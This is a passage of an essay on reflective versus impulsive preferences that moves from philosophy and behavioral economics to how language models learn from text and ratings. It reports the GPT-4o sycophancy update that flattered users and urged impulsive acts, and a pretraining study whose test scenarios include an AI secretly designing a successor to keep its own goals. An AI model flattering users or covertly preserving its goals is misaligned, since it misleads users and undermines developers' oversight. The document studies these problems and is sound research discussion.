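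Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubts that any one person could take all of this in. The traits that let someone appreciate one life can keep them from appreciating another. A being without such limits would be so unlike Ruth that she could reasonably ask why its wishes should matter to her.

These are serious problems for anyone who wants to rank all possible lives, but they matter less for a decision about smoking. Ruth's withdrawal symptoms would mostly fade within weeks, and many former smokers can tell her about life before and after quitting. She could give weight to what she would want if she knew somewhat more, without assuming that anyone could be fully informed. But someone then has to decide which information she needs, and requiring full information was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

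A further question is why information should give a preference authority. People trust a doctor's opinion because the doctor is usually right about something, such as the state of a lung. But if Ruth-Plus's wishes make quitting good for Ruth, Ruth-Plus has nothing to be right about. The best answer is probably that false beliefs stop people from getting what they want. Ruth wants a cigarette because it relaxes her. If the tension it relieves is mainly withdrawal from the previous cigarette, she is mistaken about what the cigarette does for her, and she would be a better judge of whether to smoke it if she knew this.

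This answer justifies correcting Ruth's beliefs, but not consulting a Ruth with more willpower or a calmer temperament. Yet we seem to need that other Ruth to make sense of her Mondays, since at eleven o'clock she already knows that smoking is bad for her.

### More than one ideal Ruth

Better conditions may not lead to a single result. Suppose Ruth spends a month visiting a lung ward and then a month with contented old smokers. She may become so afraid of illness that the smokers look foolish to her. If she had met the smokers first, she would have learned the same facts but might have come to see the risk as worth taking for a sociable life. The result can also depend on the choice of ideal. Brandt's vivid pictures might frighten Ruth out of smoking, but she could make her desires more coherent, as Smith requires, either by quitting or by no longer minding that she smokes.

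Ruth could choose the procedure herself, though she may be as divided about that as she is about smoking. Leaving the choice to an ideal Ruth is circular, because someone would first have to decide which version of her is ideal. Her approval of a procedure after going through it gives us little reason to trust it, since she would presumably also approve of being brainwashed by a tobacco company once it had happened.

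In practice, the endpoints may agree often enough. If Ruth would want to quit after almost any sensible kind of reflection, a machine doesn't have to identify which kind is best. Where the endpoints differ, it could leave the decision to her, much as Yudkowsky's machine would refrain from acting where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. But someone still has to choose which procedures count as sensible, and a designer who left out the contented old smokers would find more agreement than there is.

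### Is there a rational Ruth underneath?

Behavioral economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have learned a lot about the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be complete and consistent.

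Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows all the effects of both foods and could resist the cake if he judged the fruit to be better. But weighing the pleasure of the cake against the health benefits of the fruit may not give him a definite answer. If it doesn't, he can follow his inclination and take whichever is more prominent without making an error in reasoning. So removing all of Joe's errors might still not reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

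It can also be hard to say which of two inconsistent responses is the error. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen is closer to Ruth's case. Workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Infante and colleagues point out that this inconsistency doesn't settle whether an apple or a Mars bar is the more rational choice.

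Ruth is a harder case for them. They accept that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, and Ruth lacks the self-control that SuperReasoner has. If she has weighed smoking against quitting and reached a definite view, her inclinations aren't needed to settle what she prefers. The argument applies better to a smoker who has never reached a view and whose answer depends on whether they are asked after a coffee or after a coughing fit.

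*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists by distinguishing how people reason from whether their attitudes fit together, a property philosophers call structural rationality. An economist can notice that Ruth's attitudes don't fit together without supposing that a rational agent lives inside her. She intends to quit smoking, knows that this means not buying cigarettes, and buys them anyway. But her attitudes would fit together just as well if she stopped intending to quit, so consistency alone doesn't favor quitting.

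The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives reflection a more modest role. As Infante and colleagues explain, Hausman doesn't think that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. Preferences are evidence of what would be good for a person, and they are better evidence when they are well informed and undistorted. Ruth's Sunday decision could then count for more in the way that a careful measurement counts for more than a hasty one. (In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize.)

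### When thinking makes the choice worse

If reflection is only evidence of what someone values, it could be poor evidence. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' opinions of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The average correlation with the experts was 0.11 for students who analyzed why they felt as they did about the jams, compared with 0.55 for students who simply rated them. In a second study, with 243 students, thinking hard about college courses also moved people's choices away from expert opinion. Agreement with experts is an imperfect test, though, because a particular student's tastes may differ from theirs.

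Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) relied on people's own later feelings instead. They asked some students to think about why they liked or disliked a set of posters, then let all the students choose one to take home. The students who gave reasons tended to choose a different type of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that opinions formed by giving reasons might seem better informed and less impulsive. In their explanation of the regret, people focus on whatever is easy to put into words, even if it had little to do with their original reaction, and talk themselves into a new opinion, but the old one returns over time.

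These were small experiments, and later work suggests limits to the effect. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements but better at factual estimates. A bolder claim, that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after conscious thought, has not held up well. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested it with 399 people and found no advantage.

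Ruth's reasons for quitting, such as cancer and the price of cigarettes, are easy to put into words. The pleasure of standing outside with her colleagues is harder to describe, so she may well underrate it on Sunday evenings. That pleasure hardly outweighs the risk of cancer, but the chance that she underrates it is a reason not to treat whatever she writes in a list of pros and cons as her reflective preference.

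Nomy Arpaly goes further in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), arguing that people are sometimes more rational when they act against their considered judgment than when they follow it. Arpaly's example is Emily, who has always believed she should get a doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and sad in graduate school. Emily has good reasons to leave, and her feelings respond to them, although she never considers them when she deliberates. If she drops out on what she thinks is a whim, and feels ashamed of her weakness, she still acts more rationally than if she had stayed.

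Ruth's case could be like Emily's. Suppose Ruth has resolved to quit smoking this week, while nursing her dying mother, and she keeps smoking partly because she correctly senses that she wouldn't cope otherwise. Breaking the resolution might then be wiser than keeping it. But if she smokes only because withdrawal makes it hard to think about anything else, she isn't responding to a reason she had overlooked. So Arpaly's argument doesn't give impulses general authority, but it does mean that a machine can't identify the better choice just by finding out which one involved more deliberation.

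This is more of a problem for Frankfurt than for Railton, because Frankfurt treats the side Ruth takes as decisive. Railton's Ruth-Plus would know about the mother and about what quitting would do to Ruth this week, and might want her to wait a month.

### What if both choices count?

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid asking what Ruth really wants by letting choices guide a planner directly, whether or not those choices reflect underlying preferences. They describe a choice situation as a set of options, X, together with "ancillary conditions", d. These are features of the setting, such as which option is the default, that may affect what a person chooses but that the planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Roughly, option x beats option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any of the conditions the planner takes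 into account.

Bernheim and Rangel separate options from conditions by asking what would change if the planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so its color belongs to the option. But a cigarette would no longer be one that Ruth chose at eleven o'clock, so the time of her choice is an ancillary condition. They count hunger as part of the experience, and a craving seems similar. So when Ruth chooses on Sunday what to have during Monday's craving, she faces the same options as she does on Monday, but at a different time.

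Suppose she can have a cigarette, a piece of nicotine gum or nothing, and ranks them like this:

| When Ruth chooses for Monday's break | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday evening | Gum | Nothing | Cigarette |
| Monday at eleven | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |

She never chooses to have nothing when gum is available, so gum ranks above nothing. Between gum and a cigarette, she chooses gum on Sunday and the cigarette on Monday, so neither ranks above the other. The planner can rule out giving her nothing but can't choose between gum and the cigarette.

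Bernheim and Rangel accept this result because they prefer ambiguity to overruling a choice. They prove that, under weak assumptions, their rule never produces a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, so any finite list of options contains at least one that no other option beats. They also show that no other rule that always respects choice can settle more comparisons than theirs.

To get any further, the planner has to discard some of Ruth's choices. Gum comes first and the cigarette last if the planner discards Monday's choice, but the cigarette comes first if the planner discards Sunday's. Bernheim and Rangel present a case for each. A person choosing a day ahead is away from temptation, but people may also overintellectualize a pleasure in advance and appreciate it properly only in the moment. The planner can't tell from patterns of choice which argument is right.

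The planner therefore needs independent grounds for discarding a choice. According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel regard a choice as suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what they intended. For example, if a test showed that smokers in withdrawal misread prices, the planner could discard Monday's choice for that reason rather than because it favored the cigarette. It is harder to establish independently that Ruth failed to do what she intended. That claim assumes Sunday's intention is the one that counts, but she might have changed her mind.

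Even so, this rule is useful for a machine's designer. All of Ruth's choices count at first, and the designer has to justify excluding any of them instead of assuming that the calmer choice is the true one.

### Preferences as the target of alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions or values, often leave these questions open. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They searched for work that cited four influential papers on learning from human feedback, so their sample probably leans toward researchers who use preferences. Still, anyone who treats Ruth's choices as her values has taken a side in the disputes above, whether or not they say so.

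*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People construct them from reasons and values, some of which may not be comparable on a single scale. What it would mean to match someone's preferences is also unclear when they change or conflict, as Ruth's do between Sunday and Monday. The paper proposes instead that each AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on.

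The standard for Ruth's assistant would be what a good assistant does. A good assistant might remind her once of Sunday's decision and then order the cigarettes, without working out which wish is really hers. This seems sensible and resembles what people expect of one another. But whoever negotiates the standard will have to decide how hard an assistant may push someone to keep a resolution, and their answer will probably depend on how much authority they think the resolution has.

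In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference ranking can mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. They think the usual remedies depend on judgments from outside the theory of preference, because a designer can't tell from a ranking what counts as "full information" or which conditions are "ancillary". This is a fair criticism of informed-desire theories. Bernheim and Rangel largely concede it, since they expect analysts to disagree about how to separate options from conditions.

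As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would include why people care about something and how it connects with other things they care about. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health is thinking of vitality and joy, not of living as long as possible. In Ruth's case, such a model might include that she wants to keep up with her daughter on hikes and that she enjoys her smoking breaks mostly for the company. An assistant could then suggest that she and her colleagues go for a walk at eleven, an idea it could not have got from a ranking of gum, cigarettes and nothing.

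Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that these models are mostly theoretical so far. They also want to separate addictions and passing tastes from values that most people would recognize as legitimate, such as love and responsibility. This is another outside judgment, though at least an openly stated one, and it could work against someone whose values are unusual.

Preferences may also change in response to the machine learning them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from momentary urges to goals, identity and abstract values, and argue that all the layers change through interaction. Measuring a preference can also affect it, because people's answers depend on how a question is worded and whether they have to choose, rate or set a price. For example, asking Ruth every Sunday whether she wants to quit could help create a wish to quit.

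Since AI systems will influence what people want anyway, Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern that influence so that people's preferences change only in ways those people endorse on reflection, with accurate beliefs and without manipulation. They note that public health workers already consider it legitimate to try to change preferences for smoking, on the grounds that misinformation and addiction shape those preferences.

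Endorsement is a weak safeguard if the machine also shapes the reflection that leads to it. An assistant that spent a year teaching Ruth to love smoking might win her sincere approval, much as conditioning does in *Brave New World*. So might one that spent a year teaching her to hate it. Kanwal and Tran's limits on manipulation should rule out the first assistant. They may also rule out the second, depending on what counts as manipulation, and designers would have to define that without relying on their own opinion of smoking.

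## What do language models learn from impulsive text and quick ratings?

An assistant that advised Ruth about her cigarettes would probably run on a language model. Developers usually build these models in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant, typically by training it on example conversations and then on people's ratings of its answers. Impulsive behavior can get into the data at both stages, with different effects.

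### An angry post and an apology

Suppose a man writes three furious posts about his sister late at night for every apology he writes in the morning. A program that fitted a reward function to his behavior with the Boltzmann rule would infer that he values insulting her more than making peace. A language model learns to predict what he writes next rather than estimate what he values. It can correctly predict a third insult after two insults and regret after "I'm sorry about last night."

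In the earlier example of videos and articles, where most of the records came from fast moments, the Boltzmann formula put videos ahead. A predictor trained on written descriptions of the same choices would give videos a 73 percent chance of being chosen if the descriptions didn't mention speed. If they did, it could learn separate rates of 80 percent for fast choices and 10 percent for slow ones. Its estimate for slow choices would be less precise because it would have less data on them, but the surplus of fast choices wouldn't push that estimate upward.

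So a predictor doesn't mistake an impulse for a value just because the impulse is common. However, when nothing in a conversation indicates who is writing or in what mood, the model falls back on what is common in its data, like the 73 percent. A model that can write both the angry post and the apology still has to answer in some voice when the man asks what to text his sister. Post-training largely determines that voice, so the quality of the ratings matters.

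### Adding one percent to the training text

Pretraining can also affect a model's voice. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, describe a pretrained model as having a range of behaviors it may draw on when prompted to play a character, such as an AI assistant. They tested whether the training text changes that range. They varied the text's descriptions of AI, not how impulsive its writers were, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about angry posts.

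Researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to find and remove documents that discussed AI, which made up about 9 percent of the main training data. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added a small share (about 1 percent) of artificial documents, such as news articles and movie plots, in which an AI faced an important decision. The AI behaved well in the documents for one of these models and badly in the documents for the other.

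The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. For example, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals, or secretly design it to preserve the model's own goals. Some questions covered the same situations as the artificial documents, and others didn't.

| Training text | Bad action chosen, situations covered by the documents | Bad action chosen, other situations |
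|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to new situations. The good examples were only about 1 percent of the text, but they had a much larger effect than removing all the discussion of AI. So the share of documents of a given kind is a poor guide to how much they affect a model. It seems to matter more whether the text describes the character that the model will play. Furious comments mostly describe people, so they may have little effect on a model playing an assistant. Testing this guess would require training similar models on more and less impulsive writing.

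Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the difference between the model trained on ordinary text and the model that had seen good examples, but didn't remove it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time in the situations covered by the documents, compared with 9 percent for the other model.

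The model that had seen extra bad examples behaved better in the end than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in later training. If the same is true of impulsive writing, filtering it out could make the finished model slightly worse. The comparison used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence for leaving such writing in the training data.

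When the researchers added the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, most of the benefit remained. A developer who found that impulsive text had affected a model might therefore be able to correct it without retraining it from scratch.

### Premium jam as a treat

Researchers can examine whether trained models make choices that look impulsive, even if nobody has measured how impulsive text affects a model. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Some prompts mentioned a small recent reward that made the purchase feel like a reasonable treat, while others described an ordinary, practical purchase. The treat prompts made models about three and a half times as likely to choose the premium version. Other cues, such as paying with a gift card, had smaller effects in the same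 direction.

People respond to such cues too. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that people who think of jam as a luxury pay more attention to its quality and less to its price. Only 26 percent of model-cue combinations showed both changes, so the models' choices resembled people's, but apparently for different reasons. Letting models reason before they answered didn't reliably reduce the cues' effect, and sometimes increased it.

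These choices aren't impulsive as defined here, because the model has no budget and won't regret the jam the next day, though the person it shops for might. An assistant that treats a passing remark about a hard week as a reason to buy the expensive version could make an impulse purchase for someone who felt no urge to buy it.

Other evidence on models' own choices is mixed. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models discounted future rewards more steeply than people do. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that larger models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), newer models more consistently chose the gamble with the highest expected value (the average payoff weighted by probability). Older models had usually calculated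 the expected value correctly too, but other details of the situation then influenced their choices.

This change would be hard to explain if models simply learned people's impulses from text, because the newer models presumably also learned from a great deal of human writing. Later training may explain it. But a model that follows expected value in its own choices may also predict that everyone else will, which would be a problem if the model is meant to understand people.

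### Predicting people and monkeys

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles. A typical problem might offer a certain $5 or a 60 percent chance of $10. The risky option has the higher expected value, $6, but many people would take the $5. At least 15 people had answered each problem, so the researchers could compare a model's predictions with what people chose.

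When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximized expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions correlated moderately with those actual choices, at 0.61, but it predicted far more consistency than people showed. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the human participants had done.

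Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be partly responsible, because authors and editors remove mistakes from articles and books before a model learns from them. This fits the earlier evidence that filtered training text favors careful writing. Editing would then leave too few errors in the text for a model to predict people well, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about impulsive posts. But editing can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rational choice when it answered without reasoning first. Step-by-step reasoning may have led it to solve the problem instead of predicting what an ordinary person would do.

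The same team tested the reverse task, which is closer to value learning. A model was told that someone had chosen one group of candies over others, and had to judge how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked a particular candy. For example, taking candy X instead of both A and B is better evidence of liking X than taking X instead of A alone. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's ranking by strength of evidence correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from a program that assumed the Boltzmann rule, and at 0.97 with people's ranking.

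People also interpret one another as more rational than they are, so a person who checks the model's interpretation is likely to agree with it and miss the error. Suppose Ruth gives an assistant her last 50 grocery receipts and asks it to order what she likes. The receipts show cigarettes every week, and anyone who assumes she chose rationally would add them to the order. The assistant might do this even if it could write an excellent essay on nicotine addiction, because explaining addiction is a different task from suspecting it in a particular customer.

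But the candy experiment doesn't show that a model would make this mistake. Nothing in it suggested temptation, so it was sensible to assume rational choice. Like the people in Evans and colleagues' lunch experiments, a model might suspect temptation if it had other evidence, such as messages in which Ruth said she was trying to quit. A better test would give models records of real people, with and without such messages, and ask those people whether the models' conclusions were right.

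### Do newer models expect too much of people?

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including the more recent Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as predicting how people would play economic games and answer personality surveys. When models were given a player's earlier moves and had to predict the next one on a scale from 0 to 100, even the best model was off by an average of 17.7 points.

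The leading general-purpose models also made predictions that varied too little from person to person. The standard deviation of their predictions was only 53 to 70 percent of the real figure. This doesn't show that the models overestimate people's rationality, since a model that predicted the same foolish answer from everyone would also understate their variety. But it could make a model's predictions less accurate for people whose weaknesses are unusual. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, came much closer to the real variety, at 93 percent, but ranked 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals.

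A guessing game provides more direct evidence about rationality. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice 33. If everyone worked that out, the best choice would be 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. People rarely go that far. In experiments by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, only 6 percent of players picked a number below 10. Someone who picks 2 because they expect everyone else to reason perfectly will usually lose.

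In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 and 2025 play this game and its variants against opponents described to match the groups in earlier experiments. The models generally played as if their opponents were more sophisticated than human players took them to be. The researchers' university, HSE, says in *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* that the models play "too smart" and lose.

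Huang and colleagues used records of people playing the same game, and the most successful models won 17 percent of their sessions. How bad this is depends on group size, since a player no better than the others would also win about 17 percent of the time in a group of six. We also can't tell from the win rate whether the models picked numbers that were too low or too high.

*HouseholdBench* (2026) tests how well models predict households' financial behavior and beliefs. Claude Fable 5.1 came close to XGBoost, a standard statistical method, but didn't beat it. Small models given extra training for the task did better than the leading models on numerical questions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares the risky choices of reasoning and conversational models, and it also warns against treating models as reliable substitutes for people. So current models still have systematic trouble predicting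 behavior, but these newer tests don't establish whether those models overestimate people's rationality as much as GPT-4o did.

### A pattern on the surface

A model can also misread people by focusing on the wrong feature of their choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options. By coincidence, these doctors all work in family medicine. An assistant that learned only the preference for family medicine would recommend more family doctors, including ones who don't explain the options.

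To test for this, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed nine models from 2024 and 2025 series of choices by an imaginary user. In each series, a moral or social value always occurred together with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the writing styles, so that the tool that avoided harm wrote informally and the fair one wrote formally. A model that had inferred that the user cared about avoiding harm would predict that the user would choose the informal tool.

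Across more than 100,000 answers, the models followed the value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Showing the models 40 of the user's choices instead of five made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 percent, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33 percent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family.

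The value and the style explain the user's earlier choices equally well, so those choices can't show which answer is correct. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. They deliberately made the value and the style match perfectly, while ordinary life would usually include some exceptions a model could learn from. In a separate check, people predicted the expected choice 91 percent of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held. The models had to infer the value themselves, so comparing them with that figure isn't fair.

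The paper follows Frankfurt in defining deep values as things people want to want and shallow preferences as things they want. But a shallow preference isn't always an impulse, since someone may prefer formal writing after years of thought. The results are more relevant to whether an assistant can find the reason behind a choice, such as the company Ruth enjoys on her smoking breaks.

These experiments put the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them. They measure how existing models extend a pattern, not what a model would learn from millions of real ratings.

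### From 60 percent to 98 percent

Ratings change a model more directly than examples in a prompt do. In the most common method, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to give every answer a score r. The scores replace the rewards in the two-option Boltzmann formula with β = 1, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under the formula. Suppose a user describes a business plan with a serious flaw, and 60 of 100 raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. The odds are 60 to 40, so the reward model should score the flattering answer higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41.

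The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible result under the standard version of this method is

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ).

Suppose the model was at first equally likely to give either answer, and λ is 0.1. The odds of flattery become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model flatters the user 98 percent of the time because of a preference that only 60 percent of raters shared.

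Learning from text and learning from ratings differ mainly in how they treat minority views. If raters prefer flattery 60 percent of the time, a model that only predicts their choices would still give the minority's view a 40 percent chance, but training for high scores nearly eliminates that view. Recommenders can similarly magnify a small difference in clicks when they turn predictions into rankings. The effect will be less clear-cut in practice, because real training combines many kinds of feedback and rarely reaches the mathematical optimum, but even a slight surplus of impulsive ratings could noticeably change how a model behaves.

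### Four explanations of the same rating

The 60 raters who chose flattery may not have been impulsive. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* notes that raters make mistakes when they lack time, attention or care, and that answers can also mislead them. Or the 60 may disagree with the other 40 about what a good answer is.

| Explanation | Why 60 of 100 raters chose flattery | What would change their choice |
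|---|---|---|
| Impulse | They enjoyed the praise and chose before thinking | Time to reflect |
| Ignorance | They didn't notice the flaw in the plan | Learning about the flaw |
| Fatigue | They stopped reading and chose the longer answer | A rest |
| Disagreement | They think a beginner needs encouragement | Probably nothing |

A reward model would learn the same difference of 0.41 in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Making raters wait a day would help if they had answered on impulse, but it may not help if they never noticed the flaw. If the raters really disagree, treating the majority as mistaken would override a considered view, and a developer might do better to let users say whether they want encouragement or criticism.

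Asking people the same question again can help separate these explanations. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, such as the number of dependent children and the years of life the transplant would add. Participants compared 60 pairs in each session and completed up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them.

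The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to repeated questions between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient. The researchers had excluded anyone who failed the attention checks, so less careful raters would probably change their answers more often.

People who took longer on average gave less consistent answers, even after the researchers accounted for how difficult each comparison was. A developer who discarded fast ratings as impulsive would therefore lose some of the most consistent answers.

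Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, relying on fewer facts about the patients. Others changed in no clear direction, perhaps because of tiredness or wandering attention. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should adapt when someone has thought more and changed their mind, but should ignore changes caused by fatigue. It is often impossible to tell from the choices alone which has happened. Someone who stops considering a patient's past drinking may have decided that considering it is unfair, or may just want to finish the survey.

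People choosing between strangers who need a kidney feel little of the temptation they would feel from a bowl of chips or a flattering answer, so the study doesn't measure how often ratings are impulsive. But if a tenth of careful answers change when nobody is tempting the rater, a changed rating isn't enough to show that the rater was impulsive.

### Thumbs-up for flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

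The update included several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after an answer. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said in an early assessment that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also contributed.

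Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behavior generally looked good, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. In small trials, it looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

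The trials couldn't have been an independent check on the thumbs-up data, because they relied partly on the same kind of click. Flattery that earned a thumbs-up during training would presumably earn one in the trials too. The expert testers' judgments were a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI now says it will give such judgments more weight, even when the quantitative results look good.

This episode is good evidence that quick ratings can help make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the ratings were impulsive. OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and a user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may have enjoyed the praise or may have believed it. In either case, the user rates the response before the plan has failed, so the rating can't reflect the consequences.

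To find out whether people prefer flattery that serves them worse, researchers would have to randomly assign users flattering or frank advice, record their ratings immediately, and then compare their later outcomes. If users rated flattery higher but made worse decisions after it, their ratings would be a bad guide to how well the model had served them. Telling some users about the flaw in the flattering advice before they rated it would help show whether people rate such advice highly because they don't notice the flaw or because they enjoy the praise.

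In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when flattery does visible harm quickly, as when a business runs out of money, but it may help less when the harm takes years to appear. For example, a user who hears every week that their unpublished novel is brilliant may be very satisfied until a publisher rejects it.

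## What other evidence can show what people want on reflection?

To give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, OpenAI needs a way to measure it. Platforms record billions of clicks automatically, but evidence of reflective preferences is scarcer because someone usually has to design a study or a tool to collect it.

### Ten coins and a one-minute feed

The simplest approach is to ask people. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* gave Americans aged 18 to 24 two tasks. First, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, with a timer running and instructions to react instinctively. Then they saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half of the posts in each set came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy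 or fiercely partisan pages. Participants gave more coins to the high-quality posts, but while scrolling they didn't engage more with high-quality posts than with low-quality ones.

Of the 38 eligible people, 34 showed a gap between what they did and what they said they wanted. But the test was loose. Participants had a gap if they engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed but then gave that kind of content no more than one coin. Someone who spreads ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts gives six of them one coin each, so a person with no strong views who tapped on a partisan post out of curiosity could easily qualify. The researchers wanted to study how people explain the gap, so they excluded the four people without one. They interviewed 21 of the rest and left out one interview because of problems such as a poor internet connection.

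The first task recorded rushed reactions, while the second asked about an ideal, so haste may explain only part of the gap. To find out how much, researchers would have to give some people the mock feed without a timer.

In the interviews, participants ranked posts for an imaginary user, such as a 21-year-old conservative, to reduce the pressure to make themselves look good. They mostly put trustworthy sources near the top, and their rankings were less similar to a ranking by engagement than random rankings were. But they were judging what a stranger should read, and two of them took the platform's side and tried to keep the user scrolling. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed and had time to think, but they didn't know which outlets were reliable and produced something close to the engagement ranking.

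### Describing the feed you want

People can describe a whole feed in their own words instead of rating posts one at a time. In *Bonsai* (2026), El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to turn this description into a list of sources and rules, then scores each post from 0 to 10 against it. Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds.

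Some of them liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that they would see more like it. This could also help a program that learns values, since a reply would no longer also count as a request for similar posts.

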